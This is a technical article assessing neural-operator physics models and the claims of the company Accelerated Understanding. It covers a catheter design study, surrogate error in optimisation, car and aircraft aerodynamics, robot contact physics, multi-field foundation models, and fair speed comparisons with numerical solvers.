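Four numbers describe the ridges: their height h, base length L, tip position s and the distance d between neighbours. In a channel 100 µm wide, the researchers required the ridges to be less than 30 µm high, to avoid clogging the tube, and at least 50 µm apart, because the vortices at their tips weaken one another when they overlap.

Write a for the four numbers and G for the trained neural operator, which predicts how the bacteria will be distributed along the channel after 500 seconds. If ρ(x) is that distribution and upstream positions have negative x, the score is

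J(G(a)) = −∫ x ρ(x) dx, taken over x < 0

The aim is to find the value of a that minimizes the average distance the bacteria travel upstream at three flow speeds between 5 and 15 µm per second. Bacteria that end up downstream count as zero in this average.

The network was a version of the Fourier neural operator for irregular shapes. It mapped the ridged channel onto a line segment, applied five Fourier layers there and mapped the result back. Its relative error on 100 test cases was about 4%.

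| Stage | Time | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate 1,000 random designs | 10 hours | 50 |
| Train the neural operator | 20 minutes | 1 |
| Search for the best design | 15 seconds | 1 |
| Check it with the simulator | 10 minutes | 1 |

One prediction took 0.005 seconds and one simulation 10 minutes, a speed-up of 120,000. The whole project saved far less, because generating the training data took 500 processor-hours. The search took about 1,500 steps. With the simulator, that many steps would have taken 1,250 processor-hours if each needed five runs, one for the current shape and one for each of the four numbers. An adjoint solver, which calculates all the derivatives in roughly the processor time of one extra run, would have needed about 500 processor-hours, the same as the training data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used such methods. The neural operator mostly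 saved waiting time. The training simulations could run side by side, so the project took less than a day, while 1,500 simulations in a row take more than ten days.

The best design had ridges 30 µm high and 62.26 µm apart. The height was the maximum the researchers allowed, so without that limit the search would probably have produced taller ridges that blocked more of the tube. The tip position was −19.56 µm. By the ranges given in the paper, training designs with that spacing had tip positions between −15.6 and 15.6 µm, so the search had apparently gone outside the range of the network's training data. The design therefore needed to be checked with a final simulation, which confirmed the predicted distribution.

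### What the hundredfold reduction measured

Anandkumar told Business Standard that her team did not have to print the candidate designs and experimented "only at the end". That is nearly right, though the researchers did test the best design before printing any tubes. They etched it into flat channels and watched bacteria in them under a microscope. All the upstream swimmers they observed eventually turned back, but bacteria also collected in the sharp corners beside the ridges, where the liquid hardly moves. The score used in the search measured only distance, so it did not penalize such corners, and the researchers rounded them off by hand.

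They then printed this one design, scaled up 16-fold, as rings inside a tube. The paper gives the inner diameter as 1.6 mm in one place and 1.6 cm in another, but the 1 mm spacing of the rings fits only the smaller figure. One end of each tube sat in a reservoir of *E. coli* while a pump pushed liquid in from the other. After an hour, the researchers cut each tube into 2 cm pieces, cultured the liquid from each piece for 24 hours and counted the colonies. The bacteria had only one hour to swim, although Scientific American reports the result as if the catheter had resisted them for 24 hours.

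The ringed tubes had about ten times fewer bacteria than smooth printed tubes when the liquid was still, and over a hundred times fewer at 8.9 ml per hour. The hundredfold reduction applies only to that flow rate. Adults typically produce 25 to 60 ml of urine an hour, but the researchers chose lower rates because contamination is worse there. The average flow speed in the tube was about 1.2 mm per second, roughly 80 times the fastest flow in the simulations. The design still worked, which is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence that the neural operator is accurate.

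The experiment also does not show how much the neural operator contributed, since it did not include a tube with unoptimised ridges. In simulations its contribution was modest. The optimised ridges were 5% more effective than the initial triangles, according to Medical Xpress' *Aided by AI, new catheter design helps prevent bacterial infections* (2024), and about 20% better than the shapes in the training data, according to the paper. Most of the hundredfold reduction probably came from putting ridges in the tube at all, an idea the researchers got from studying how bacteria swim.

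The catheter also needs more work before hospitals can use it. Glenn Werneburg, a urologist at the Cleveland Clinic who was not involved, called the results "pretty exciting" but pointed out that other bacterial species also infect catheters and behave differently. Bacteria on catheters live in biofilms, layers of cells stuck to a surface, and an hour is too short to test for those. Anandkumar agreed that modelling other species may take more research and data.

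### Following the gradient

The catheter search is a concrete case of the "directional feedback" that Anandkumar promises from the company's model. Starting from some shape a, it repeats the step

a_new = a − γ ∇J

where γ sets the size of the step and the gradient ∇J lists how much the score changes when each number in a goes up by one unit. Suppose one more micrometre of height would lower the score by 2%, and one more micrometre of spacing would raise it by 1%. The search then makes the ridges taller and moves them closer together, changing the height twice as much as the spacing. At the new shape it calculates a new gradient.

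Software gets the gradient by working backwards through the network. It calculates how the score J depends on the predicted distribution, then how the distribution depends on the last layer, and so on back to the four design numbers. This works best if the network has no kinks. Azizzadenesheli, Kovachki and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design* that this is one reason neural operators usually avoid activation functions that cut off abruptly at zero. The catheter network used a smooth activation function.

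Plain gradient steps can be slow and get stuck in a shape that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Zhou and colleagues used BFGS, which chooses better steps by estimating from successive gradients how the slope is changing. Whenever the search got stuck, they restarted it from a randomly altered copy of the best shape so far.

With only four numbers to adjust, engineers could manage without gradients. Gradients matter more for a chip layout or an aircraft wing with thousands of adjustable numbers, but they can improve only the numbers engineers have chosen to adjust. The catheter search could adjust triangles but could not have produced a spiral groove, because the researchers had already chosen to use triangles. If the company wants its model to help with inventions, a person or a language model still has to propose what kind of design to optimise.

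### When the search exploits the model's errors

A surrogate's score is the true score plus an error:

J_surrogate(a) = J_true(a) + e(a)

The search minimises the sum, so it may pick a design only because e is very negative there. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the surrogate's errors are independent and typically 4% of the score. The design with the best predicted score will look about 13% better than the others by chance. Similar shapes tend to have similar errors, so the effect is usually weaker than this, but it is easily large enough to matter when the expected gain is 5%.

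The surrogate's gradients, which the search follows, can also be wrong, because a small error can have a steep slope. For example, if the true score falls by 0.5% for each micrometre of height, and the surrogate's error is a sine wave with an amplitude of 1% that repeats every 10 µm, the error's slope reaches 2π × 1/10, or about 0.63% per micrometre. In some places the gradient then points the wrong way, although the predicted score is never off by more than 1%. Most studies of surrogates report how accurately they predict results, which does not guarantee accurate gradients. A customer would have to test the gradients as well, for example by making a suggested change in a solver and checking whether the design improves.

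If the solver's result for the winning design differs from the surrogate's prediction, engineers can add that result to the training data, retrain the surrogate and search again. This removes the error where the search found it. They can also keep the search close to the training designs, or train several networks and distrust designs for which their predictions differ. These last two methods are safer but make surprising designs harder to find.

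Checking a result with a solver does not reveal the solver's own errors. The catheter simulator treated bacteria as tiny spheres without tails in a flat channel, and Zhou and colleagues used it to guide their experiments rather than to predict the outcome exactly. Anandkumar's essay mentions a larger case, in which AI had supposedly discovered 2.2 million new structures but experiments found that many of the materials did not work as predicted. She argues that building physical laws into AI can reduce or even eliminate the need for prototypes. Reducing the need seems realistic, and the catheter is a fair example, but eliminating it would require equations that include everything that matters, which the catheter simulator's equations did not.

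### Cars and aircraft

The company trained its model on aerospace, among other areas of physics, according to Summify. It has not announced an aerospace product or customer. After the catheter study, Anandkumar told Scientific American that she hoped to use AI to design energy-efficient aeroplane propellers. Her most relevant earlier work is on cars.

A vehicle's drag is the backward force of the air on its surface:

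D = ∮ (p n_x + τ_x) dA

The sum runs over the whole surface, p is the air pressure, n_x is how far the surface faces into or away from the wind, and τ_x is the friction of the air as it slides past. High pressure on the front of a car and low pressure behind it both add to its drag. To get p and τ_x, a numerical solver has to calculate the flow in a large volume around the vehicle, with very small cells near the surface.

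The Fourier layer is hard to apply to cars and aircraft because the fast Fourier transform needs a regular grid, while a solver's mesh follows the curves of the body. On irregular points, the computation needed for a Fourier transform grows with the square of the number of points. GINO, a geometry-informed neural operator that Anandkumar and colleagues at Nvidia and Caltech introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by using two kinds of layer. A graph layer collects information from the irregular points near each point of a regular grid. Fourier layers then process the regular grid, which lets the front of the car influence the flow at the back. Another graph layer carries the results to the car's surface.

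GINO learned to predict the pressure on car bodies from 500 simulations. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report that it was 26,000 times faster than a solver running on graphics processors, which would cut a ten-hour simulation to 1.4 seconds. That comparison is fairer than one with a solver on ordinary processors, but it counts only the time to calculate drag for a new shape and leaves out the training simulations.

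The usefulness of such a prediction depends on its error in drag, which can be much larger or smaller than its error in pressure. At 30 metres per second, the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air is about 540 pascals. If a surrogate underestimates the pressure behind a car by 1% of that, it overestimates the drag by about 3% for a car with a drag coefficient of 0.30. Errors that alternate between too high and too low would mostly cancel out. Aircraft need more accurate predictions. An airliner in cruise has roughly 18 newtons of lift for every newton of drag, so a pressure error that is tiny relative to the lift can be large relative to the drag. Small errors in drag also matter because aircraft makers will redesign a wing tip to save 1% of fuel.

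More recent surrogates work on much larger meshes. In February 2025, Emmi AI, which develops physics models for engineering, released AB-UPT. It handles 9 million cells on a vehicle's surface and 140 million in the surrounding air on a single graphics processor. It works directly from the raw shape, so engineers don't have to build a new mesh for every design, which can take longer than running the surrogate.

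AB-UPT is a transformer. Full attention between 140 million points would require about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, so only a limited set of anchor points attend to one another, and every other point attends only to the anchors. With 10,000 anchors, this reduces the total to about 1.4 trillion pairs. AB-UPT is another exception to Anandkumar's argument that transformers cannot handle industrial simulations, although it depends on the anchors capturing everything about the flow that matters at the other points.

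Accelerated Understanding's model could have an advantage where the flow changes over time. With five quantities per cell, five trillion values would cover about 7,000 moments on a mesh of 140 million cells. Engineers could use this detail to study the shaking of a wing near a stall or the noise of landing gear, which a time-averaged flow does not show.

Unlike cars, airliners also fly fast enough for shock waves to form. An airliner cruises slightly below the speed of sound, but the air flowing over the top of the wing speeds up and becomes supersonic. Further back, it slows down again in a shock wave, where the pressure jumps over a distance of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. A slight change in the wing's shape can move the shock by several centimetres. A surrogate that can't locate the shock precisely will tend to average the possible positions into a gradual pressure rise, which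 gives a physically impossible flow and probably the wrong drag.

Training data for such flows has been scarce. In December 2025, Emmi AI noted that existing aerospace datasets mostly cover two-dimensional slices through a wing. It announced a new dataset of about 30,000 simulations of three-dimensional wings near the speed of sound, each with its own shape and flow conditions, which is about 60 times as many simulations as GINO had for cars. Accelerated Understanding, like any company that wants one model for all of physics, has to find or generate data like this.

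### Robots

The founders told Dastin that the same AI could power robotics, but have said little else about that use. Anandkumar's closest earlier research is on drones. A Caltech profile, *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar*, credits her algorithms with making autonomous drone flights safer. Handling objects is a different problem because forces appear suddenly when things touch, whereas the force of the air on a drone changes fairly smoothly as the drone moves.

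For two rigid objects with a gap g between them and a contact force f that pushes them apart, the rule is

g ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, g · f = 0

The contact force between two objects is zero while there is a gap between them and appears when the gap closes. Friction adds a second abrupt change. An object in a robot's grip stays put until the sideways force exceeds μf, where μ is the coefficient of friction and f is the force pressing the surfaces together, and then it slides. If the object is soft, like a sponge or a bag of rice, the robot must also predict how it will deform, because that changes where the fingers touch it.

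If the stiffness of the contact is 100,000 newtons per metre, a 300-gram cup that lands on a hard table at 0.2 metres per second stays in contact for about 5 milliseconds before it bounces. The force peaks at about 35 newtons, 12 times the cup's weight. Robots often adjust the force in their joints up to 1,000 times a second, so a model used for control must return a result within a few milliseconds. A query spread across many machines would be far too slow. The model could still help engineers design a gripper, or generate training data for a smaller network that runs on the robot.

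Smooth models have trouble with sudden contact. If a Fourier layer keeps 50 waves over a one-second recording, its shortest wave lasts 20 milliseconds, four times as long as the cup's impact. The rest of the network has to supply the missing detail. If it fails, the model predicts a weak force before the objects touch and too low a peak when they do. Small errors can also change the outcome. A robot finger a millimetre too far to the left may knock a bottle over instead of gripping it, and a model that averages the two outcomes would predict a bottle that leans without falling.

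Contact also interferes with directional feedback. While a finger is still in the air, moving it slightly closer to a cup leaves the force on the cup at zero. The gradient is therefore zero too, so the robot can't use it to work out which way to reach. Some robot simulators, such as MuJoCo, soften the contact rule, which makes the calculations easier but lets objects sink into each other slightly. A neural operator's tendency to blur contact could have the same benefit by accident, but only if the blur were small and predictable.

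Other companies address the same need with world models, which learn how scenes change mainly from video. Dastin names start-ups overseen by the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. One example of the method is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict a summary of the hidden parts of each clip rather than their individual pixels. Meta then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. To pick something up, the robot receives a picture of the goal, tests possible movements in the model and carries out the one whose predicted result best matches the picture. This worked with robot arms in laboratories that were not in the model's training data.

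Video is plentiful, and a world model trained on it doesn't need equations for a crumpled shirt. But a camera does not record force. A full carton of milk looks like an empty one, and a wet floor may look dry. At 30 frames a second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, so the entire impact of a dropped cup can occur between two of them. Accelerated Understanding is pursuing a model that would also predict what isn't visible. According to Summify, the founders regard the fixed resolution of other world models as a weakness for precise engineering.

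Accelerated Understanding's approach has a different limitation: an equation for contact requires the object's weight, stiffness and friction, and a robot in a kitchen doesn't have these values in advance. It would have to infer them within milliseconds from the little its cameras and fingers sense as it starts to grip the object.

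## One model for many kinds of physics

Almost every neural operator described so far does a single job. The catheter network cannot predict a chip's temperature, and a network trained on one chip often needs new training for the next. Accelerated Understanding wants one model to do all these jobs. Dastin paraphrases Anandkumar as saying that one AI could handle any physics query for the business world, in place of "brittle and bespoke" mathematical models for each use.

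"Brittle" fairly describes many surrogates, such as the lithography network that lost accuracy on pieces of mask larger than its training examples, but it describes numerical solvers less well. A commercial solver such as COMSOL already handles heat, flow and electromagnetism, and it works for a new material once an engineer enters the material's properties. But the engineer also has to choose the equation, whereas a neural operator learns the system's behavior from examples.

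Anandkumar's claim could mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. It could mean that one network design works in every field if trained separately for each, that one trained network works in all the fields it was trained on, or that this network also gives correct answers in fields missing from its training. Taken literally, "any physics query" requires the last of these, because no training set can cover everything a company might ask.

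### One design for every field

In theory, a single design is enough. Anandkumar points out in her essay that neural operators are universal approximators. Let G be the true operator, for example the one that turns a chip's power map into its temperatures. If G is continuous, then for any tolerance ε there is a neural operator N such that

‖N(a) − G(a)‖ < ε for every input a in K

where K is a suitably limited set of inputs. The theorem guarantees only that N exists. N might be impractically large, and training might never find it. The theorem also requires a small change in the input to cause only a small change in the output. The robot finger that either grips a bottle or knocks it over breaks this condition at the point where the outcome switches.

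Versions of the Fourier neural operator have worked for lithography, carbon dioxide storage, plasma, weather and swimming bacteria. But researchers usually had to adapt the design, using spherical harmonics for the globe, graph layers for car bodies and nested grids for reservoirs.

These changes can matter a great deal, as the spherical design did for FourCastNet's stability. Anandkumar says AI with built-in geometry has also performed better on unfamiliar molecules and proteins. A model for every field must include many such features or omit them, and the company has not said which it chose.

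### Why fields might share one network

The heat equation gives a good reason to expect that one trained network could serve several fields. Heat takes roughly L²/α to spread over a distance L. With distance measured in units of L and time in units of L²/α, the equation becomes

∂u/∂s = ∇²u

where s is the rescaled time. The material has dropped out. For a millimetre of silicon, one unit of time is about 11 milliseconds, and for 100 metres of rock it is about 300 years. Otherwise, a hot spot of the same relative shape spreads in exactly the same way in both. A network that had learned heat conduction in chips could therefore predict it in uniform rock without ever seeing an example, provided someone gave it the right scale.

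Other equations share parts. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) names diffusion and advection (the transport of something by a flow) as structures that let knowledge carry over between phenomena. Both appear in the equations for geothermal heat and for the magnetic field in a plasma.

The same starting state can develop in different ways. A warm patch spreads out in a solid, but in a liquid it also rises. A single temperature map is not enough to predict which will happen, so a general model needs more information. Users can supply the equation and the material properties, or the model can infer the physics from the system's state at several earlier moments.

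### The company's result

According to Summify's account of their podcast interview, the founders say that one large model trained on several areas of physics did better than separate, equally large models trained on one area each. They deliberately chose areas that look different, including semiconductors, energy and aerospace. They attribute the gain to principles the areas share, such as conservation of energy and causality.

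The company has not published a paper on this comparison or any figures from it, and has not disclosed how many areas the test covered, how it measured error or how large the gain was. An average improvement could also hide a loss in some fields. If errors fell from 4% to 2% in two fields and rose from 2% to 3% in a third, the average would improve by one percentage point, but customers in the third field would be worse off.

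Comparing the shared model with "equally large" specialists also favours the shared model. A very large network trained on data from only one field may memorise its examples, and a smaller specialist could do better. A customer would want to know how the shared model compares with the best specialist of any size. Still, if each specialist had as many parameters as the shared model, the shared model outperformed them with a fraction of their combined parameters, which would be useful even if the margin was small.

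Anandkumar had made a similar claim two years before the launch. In *Teaching physics to AI* (2024), an interview with Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, she said "we" had built a model about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with up to 1.5 billion parameters. She said it learned several kinds of PDE, including fluid flow, heat transfer and wave propagation, and did better than narrow models. She gave no figures there either. The company existed by then, but the interview does not mention it, so the model may have come from her academic research.

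The plan goes back to at least February 2024, when Anandkumar's slides showed a foundation model that would train on several PDE datasets, including long three-dimensional simulations and irregular meshes. Researchers would then fine-tune it (train it a little more) for each task. This is a more modest aim than answering any query without further training. The company has not said whether it fine-tunes its model for customers.

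### Simulated examples, from easy to hard

A general physics model needs examples from many fields. According to Latent Space, the open datasets in many of these fields have only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Accelerated Understanding therefore uses numerical solvers to generate training data, according to Summify. It starts with simpler equations and low resolutions and moves on to harder ones, an approach called a curriculum.

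A curriculum for heat might start with conduction in a uniform block, add a steady flow that carries heat, and finish with a liquid whose flow depends on its temperature. A network that already predicts conduction well has less to learn when the flow is added. Anandkumar told Shaastra that this order reduces the data needed on complex phenomena.

Starting at low resolution also saves computing time. With the simple heat solver described earlier, halving the spacing makes a three-dimensional simulation take 32 times as long. The computing time for 100 fine simulations would therefore be enough for 10 fine ones and 2,880 at twice the spacing. Anandkumar's essay describes earlier research on chaotic systems in which her team first trained a neural operator on coarse simulations, then fine-tuned it with a small number of fine ones and with physical constraints.

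A network can learn errors from coarse simulations, though. If the grid is too coarse to contain small eddies, the simulated flow may mix too slowly everywhere, and a few fine examples have to correct what the network learned from thousands of coarse ones. They also have to include the situations where small eddies matter.

GeoPT, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides some outside support for starting with simple physics. *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range* (Shipps, 2026) describes how GeoPT first trains networks on virtual, three-dimensional versions of everyday mechanical interactions. The networks then simulate more efficiently and accurately how vehicles and other objects respond to wind and water.

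A physics company, like a language model developer, can choose the order of its training data. It can also simulate more examples of whatever its model gets wrong, but only where a reliable solver exists. Language model developers cannot produce correct new text by solving an equation.

### The penalty for breaking the equation

The company also penalises the model during training when its predictions violate the PDE. It has not published its formula, but for the heat equation a standard version is

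Loss = (1/M) Σ (u − u_solver)² + λ · (1/N) Σ (∂u/∂t − α∇²u)²

The first part compares the predicted temperature u with the solver's at M points. The second part squares the residual at N points, which need no solver data. The number λ sets how much the equation counts relative to the data.

Take the earlier example of a thin rod, where a point at 30 degrees sits between two at 20 and αΔt/Δx² is 0.25. According to the solver's rule, the point should drop to 25. Suppose the network predicts 27. Multiplied by the time step, the residual is

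27 − 30 − 0.25 · (20 − 2·30 + 20) = 2 degrees

and its square is 4. A prediction of 26 would reduce this to 1, so training adjusts the network towards lower temperatures, although nobody has run the solver for this case.

The penalty can also correct errors in the training data. Suppose the true temperature is 25 but a coarse solver gave 25.5. If the residual is again measured in degrees, the loss is lowest at 25.25 when λ is 1 and at 25.1 when λ is 4. A model can therefore become more accurate than its training simulations, as Anandkumar argues.

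But the equation alone does not show which number is wrong. In the rod example, the residual would also be zero if the network changed its earlier temperature from 30 to 34 and kept its prediction of 27. The model also needs the starting temperatures and the conditions at the edges, and training must penalise errors there too.

The penalty can even make predictions worse if the equation is incomplete. Silicon conducts heat about a quarter less well at 100°C than at room temperature. A penalty that used the room-temperature conductivity would push the model to predict temperatures that are too low around a chip's hot spots, and the lower residual would make the prediction look more accurate than it is.

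Shock waves cause a different problem. Pressure changes almost instantly across a shock, so the slope estimated from neighbouring grid points doubles each time the spacing halves. The penalty can therefore be large even for a correct prediction, and a network can reduce it by blurring the shock. Solvers for supersonic flow avoid this problem by balancing the mass, momentum and energy that enter and leave each cell, and a training penalty could do the same.

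Training on many kinds of physics is harder because their penalties must be made comparable. The heat residual is a rate, in degrees per second. If a one-degree temperature wave fades 10% too slowly, the residual is nearly a trillion times larger for the millimetre of silicon than for the 100 metres of rock. Squaring raises the ratio to almost 10²⁴, so with a single λ the rock would have almost no effect on training. Rescaling time and distance as above solves this for pure conduction. Making the penalties comparable is harder when a problem has several time scales, as in a geothermal reservoir, where pressure spreads in days and heat in centuries.

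### General physics models from other groups

Outside groups have published more about their general models than the company has, although their models use different designs. One of these, Walrus, comes from Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that includes scientists at the Flatiron Institute in New York. According to the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words*, Walrus was trained on 15 terabytes of data from 19 scenarios, with 63 fields such as density, velocity and pressure. The scenarios include merging neutron stars, sound waves and layers of the Earth's atmosphere.

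All of these are fluids or behave somewhat like fluids, so Walrus is broad within one large part of physics. Its lead developer, Michael McCabe, makes a more cautious claim than Anandkumar. He hopes that wide training will give the model "a better chance of generalizing" to users' problems, because physics that is new in one field may be familiar in another.

The General Physics Transformer is a smaller effort with a clear answer to the problem of recognising the physics. Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*. Their network never receives the equation. It takes in four successive snapshots of a two-dimensional system and estimates how fast each quantity is changing. A simple numerical step then gives the next snapshot:

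X_next = X + Δt · ∂X/∂t

X stands for all the quantities at all the points. Wiesner and colleagues varied the time between snapshots and rescaled each dataset separately, so that the network had to infer each system's speed and scale from the snapshots themselves. They trained it on seven datasets with more than 2.4 million snapshots, or 1.8 terabytes. The datasets covered shock waves, convection, flow around obstacles and two fluids in porous material.

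When predicting one step ahead, the model had about a seventh of the squared error of DPOT, the next-best model, so its typical error was about 2.6 times smaller. It was the most accurate on every dataset except the one with shock waves. A standard image-processing network with no physics-specific features also beat Poseidon and MPP, two models designed for several kinds of physics. A design meant to be general may therefore be a poor choice even for the mixture of fields it trains on.

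Errors built up in every model over 24 steps, and by the end Poseidon was slightly ahead. Wiesner and colleagues write that none of the models could make high-fidelity predictions, let alone replace numerical solvers.

This comparison shows that one set of weights can handle several kinds of two-dimensional flow. It does not test Accelerated Understanding's finding, because it compares general models only with each other, not with specialists trained on one field. The company's claim also covers a much wider range of physics in three dimensions, and engineers would need much greater accuracy.

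### Physics that was not in the training data

Wiesner and colleagues also report that their model made "plausible" predictions for physical systems it had not been trained on. These may be enough for a scientist exploring what a system could do, but for an engineer, a plausible prediction that is wrong can be worse than obvious nonsense. If a realistic temperature map is ten degrees too cool, the engineer may not notice the error.

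*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tests transfer more systematically. Its benchmark varies the physical regime, the time scale and how much the test data differ from the training data, whereas many earlier comparisons gave only an average score. The researchers found that current models are "conditional rather than universal generalists".

They also tested whether pretraining (general training before training for a specific task) helped, by comparing models of the same size across combinations of network design and PDE. Pretraining made the results worse in 37.5% of the combinations. Larger pretrained models did worse than the small baseline in a quarter of their tests.

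Pretraining therefore helped or did no harm in 62.5% of the combinations, which fits the idea that fields share useful structure. But a customer could not assume it would help with a particular problem. The researchers conclude that too little data and too small a model are only part of the explanation, and that the models have limited ability to learn physics that transfers to other problems.

The company could reply that its model is far larger, and that tests of small physics models might miss abilities that appear only with scale, as some did in language models. This is possible, but the result for larger models counts against assuming it. A fair test would be to leave one whole field out of the training, increase the model's size several times and see whether its errors in that field fell steadily.

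Materials under extreme loads are a good example of a difficult new field. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained models, Poseidon and MORPH, on two problems, one where a shock wave deforms the boundary between materials and one where a material cracks and breaks. Each model had to predict the final state from the first.

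MORPH was more accurate on the shock problem, while Poseidon was modestly better on fracture. Pretraining could help when there were few examples of the new problem, but the benefit shrank as the researchers added more examples. They suspect that training mostly on fluids is not enough for shocks and fracture. Accelerated Understanding's wider training might do better on these problems if it includes solids that break.

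### Nvidia's family of separate models

Nvidia, where Anandkumar developed much of the earlier work, has taken nearly the opposite approach with Apollo, a family of open models for separate fields announced in November 2025. The models cover semiconductors, structural mechanics, weather and climate, fluid dynamics and electromagnetism, with another group for problems that combine several kinds of physics, such as fusion. Nvidia uses neural operators among other designs, so the two companies differ more in how widely they train a model than in which kind of network they use.

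Nvidia said Apollo's users would include Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, which make equipment for chip factories. It also named the design software companies Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys and the simulation companies Luminary Cloud, PhysicsX and Rescale. These companies can train the models further on their own data. Accelerated Understanding has no comparable public list of users.

Engineers can build what they know about each field into separate models. For example, a weather model can work on a sphere, and a car model can follow the curves of the body. Separate models can also be smaller. Storing a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes, which would fill ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, while FourCastNet 3 produces a global forecast on one chip.

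Separate models are also simpler to test. If Accelerated Understanding retrained its single model to improve predictions for aircraft, the predictions for chips could change too, and a chip maker would have to repeat its tests. Retraining a separate aircraft model would leave the chip model unchanged.

The best argument for one model is that real machines, such as stacked chips, combine several kinds of physics. Ten kinds of physics can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so training a separate model for every combination soon becomes impractical. In her essay, Anandkumar compares physical systems to words that combine into sentences and predicts that a foundation model could learn how the parts fit together. A good test would be to train a model on heat and mechanical stress separately, then see whether it can predict the behavior of a chip in which each affects the other.

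A single model could also help in fields with little data of their own. A specialist model for a new battery material might have only 50 simulations to learn from, while a general model would start with what it had learned about diffusion and heat elsewhere. The extreme-loading study found benefits mainly when data was scarce. The advantage would probably be smaller for a chip maker with years of simulations of similar products.

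The two strategies may end up similar, with general training first and fine-tuning for each customer afterwards, much as Anandkumar's 2024 slides proposed. Fine-tuning can make a network lose old abilities as it learns new ones. *Frozen in Time* (2026) studies this forgetting in a physics foundation model adapted from simulations to real data. A chip maker might not mind if its copy became worse at predicting airflow, but it would then own a bespoke model again and would have to check whether that model was still brittle.

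## How the model compares with numerical solvers

Engineers in most of Accelerated Understanding's markets already have numerical solvers they trust, so the company has to show that its model is better or cheaper. By early December 2026, it had published no benchmark or technical report comparing the model with those solvers. Every speed-up linked to its founders comes from their earlier research.

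| Comparison with solvers | The company's model | The founders' earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No figure | 10,000 to 1,000,000 times faster |
| One model instead of a custom one for each problem | Claimed, no figure | A separate network for each problem |
| Fewer experiments | Claimed, no figure | One set of experiments for the catheter |
| A whole process at once | Queries of up to five trillion values, no comparison of running times | One pass instead of many iterations |

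The reported speedups vary widely, even for the same use. For weather forecasting, Business Standard gives "thousands of times faster", while Caltech says tens of thousands. The founders' claims have also grown. In 2023, Azizzadenesheli, Anandkumar and colleagues wrote that neural operators were four to five orders of magnitude faster than solvers. In her 2026 essay, Anandkumar says four to six.

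The claim about experiments compares the model with laboratory work rather than with solvers. Solvers also replace experiments. For example, aircraft makers simulate a wing many times before they build one. A faster model saves further experiments only if it lets engineers examine designs that they did not have time to simulate before.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues add that running a trained neural operator does not take the deep expertise that many solvers require. The user doesn't need expertise in choosing a mesh or a time step, but has to judge whether a new problem is close enough to the training data, which can be just as hard.

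### A whole process in one query

The company's model treats time as a fourth dimension, so one pass could produce a thousand moments together, while a solver has to compute each moment from the one before. Producing them together takes a lot of memory. The earlier example of a gas in a box has 1,000 points along each side, five quantities at each point and 1,000 recorded moments. A solver needs to hold only a few moments at a time, at five billion values each, while the model has to hold all five trillion values.

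Moving that much data also limits the speed-up. Suppose a solver takes ten steps between recorded moments, or 10,000 in all, and updates 200 million points a second on one graphics processor, a realistic rate for a modern gas solver. It would finish in about 14 hours. Suppose the model has four layers, with 32 features at each grid point. Reading and writing each layer's output just once would move about 500 terabytes, which takes nearly three minutes at 3 terabytes a second. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the model would be at most about 300 times faster in total processor time.

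If a solver took 1,000 steps between recorded moments, the limit would rise to about 30,000. Predicting a whole process at once is therefore most useful where a solver needs many tiny steps. Compressing the data would also raise the limit, but Summify reports that the company's model works without compression.

### Five trillion values beside the largest solver runs

The query, at five trillion pieces of data, is large by the standard of solver runs but far from a record. Dastin compares it with what language models can take in, but solver runs are a better comparison. A turbulence simulation on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used a grid with 32,768 points along each side, or about 35 trillion in total. With three components of velocity at each point, one instant has about 106 trillion values, 21 times the company's figure. A 2025 simulation of rocket exhaust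 had more than a quadrillion unknowns, over 200 times the company's figure.

If the company's five trillion values cover 1,000 moments, each moment has five billion values, and one moment of the Frontier simulation has about 21,000 times as many.

Numerical solvers reached the scale of five trillion values long ago. In 2002, researchers in Japan used the Earth Simulator supercomputer to simulate turbulence on a grid with 4,096 points along each side. Twenty-five snapshots of that simulation would contain about five trillion values.

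These solver runs used some of the largest computers in the world, and the company has not said how much computing power its query used. Answering it in minutes on a few dozen processors would be impressive, but if it took thousands of processors for days, a solver might have needed less computing power.

The number of values in a prediction does not by itself show how accurate it is. Suppose a model predicts a sound wave that travels 1% too fast. After 50 wavelengths, the predicted wave is half a wavelength ahead, so it has peaks where the real one has troughs. Using five trillion values instead of five million would add detail but would not correct this error.

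### What a fair speed-up requires

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) state that a neural network must be compared with a solver at equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the solver must be efficient for the problem. They also recommend justifying the choice of hardware and reporting how many times the network must be used before it saves as much computation as its training required.

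The speeds of a surrogate and a solver should be compared at equal accuracy, because a solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. For the simple heat solver described earlier, the error grows with the square of the spacing between points, while the work in three dimensions falls with the fifth power of the spacing. If a surrogate's error is 100 times the solver's, an engineer who can accept that error could instead make the solver's spacing ten times wider, and the solver would run 100,000 times faster. This works only if the coarser grid can still represent the shapes that matter, such as the solder bumps in a stacked chip.

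The choice of solver can matter just as much. One network in McGreivy and Hakim's review was reportedly two to three times faster than state-of-the-art solvers for Poisson's equation, which has the same form as the equation for steady heat flow in a uniform material. The solver in that comparison took almost 20 seconds on a 256 × 256 grid. McGreivy and Hakim used a direct method that took 12 milliseconds, about a thousand times faster than the network.

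Hardware also affects the comparison, because neural networks usually run on GPUs and many solvers run on CPUs. McGreivy and Hakim think it is usually fairest to run both on GPUs, but they allow exceptions because some solvers gain little from GPUs.

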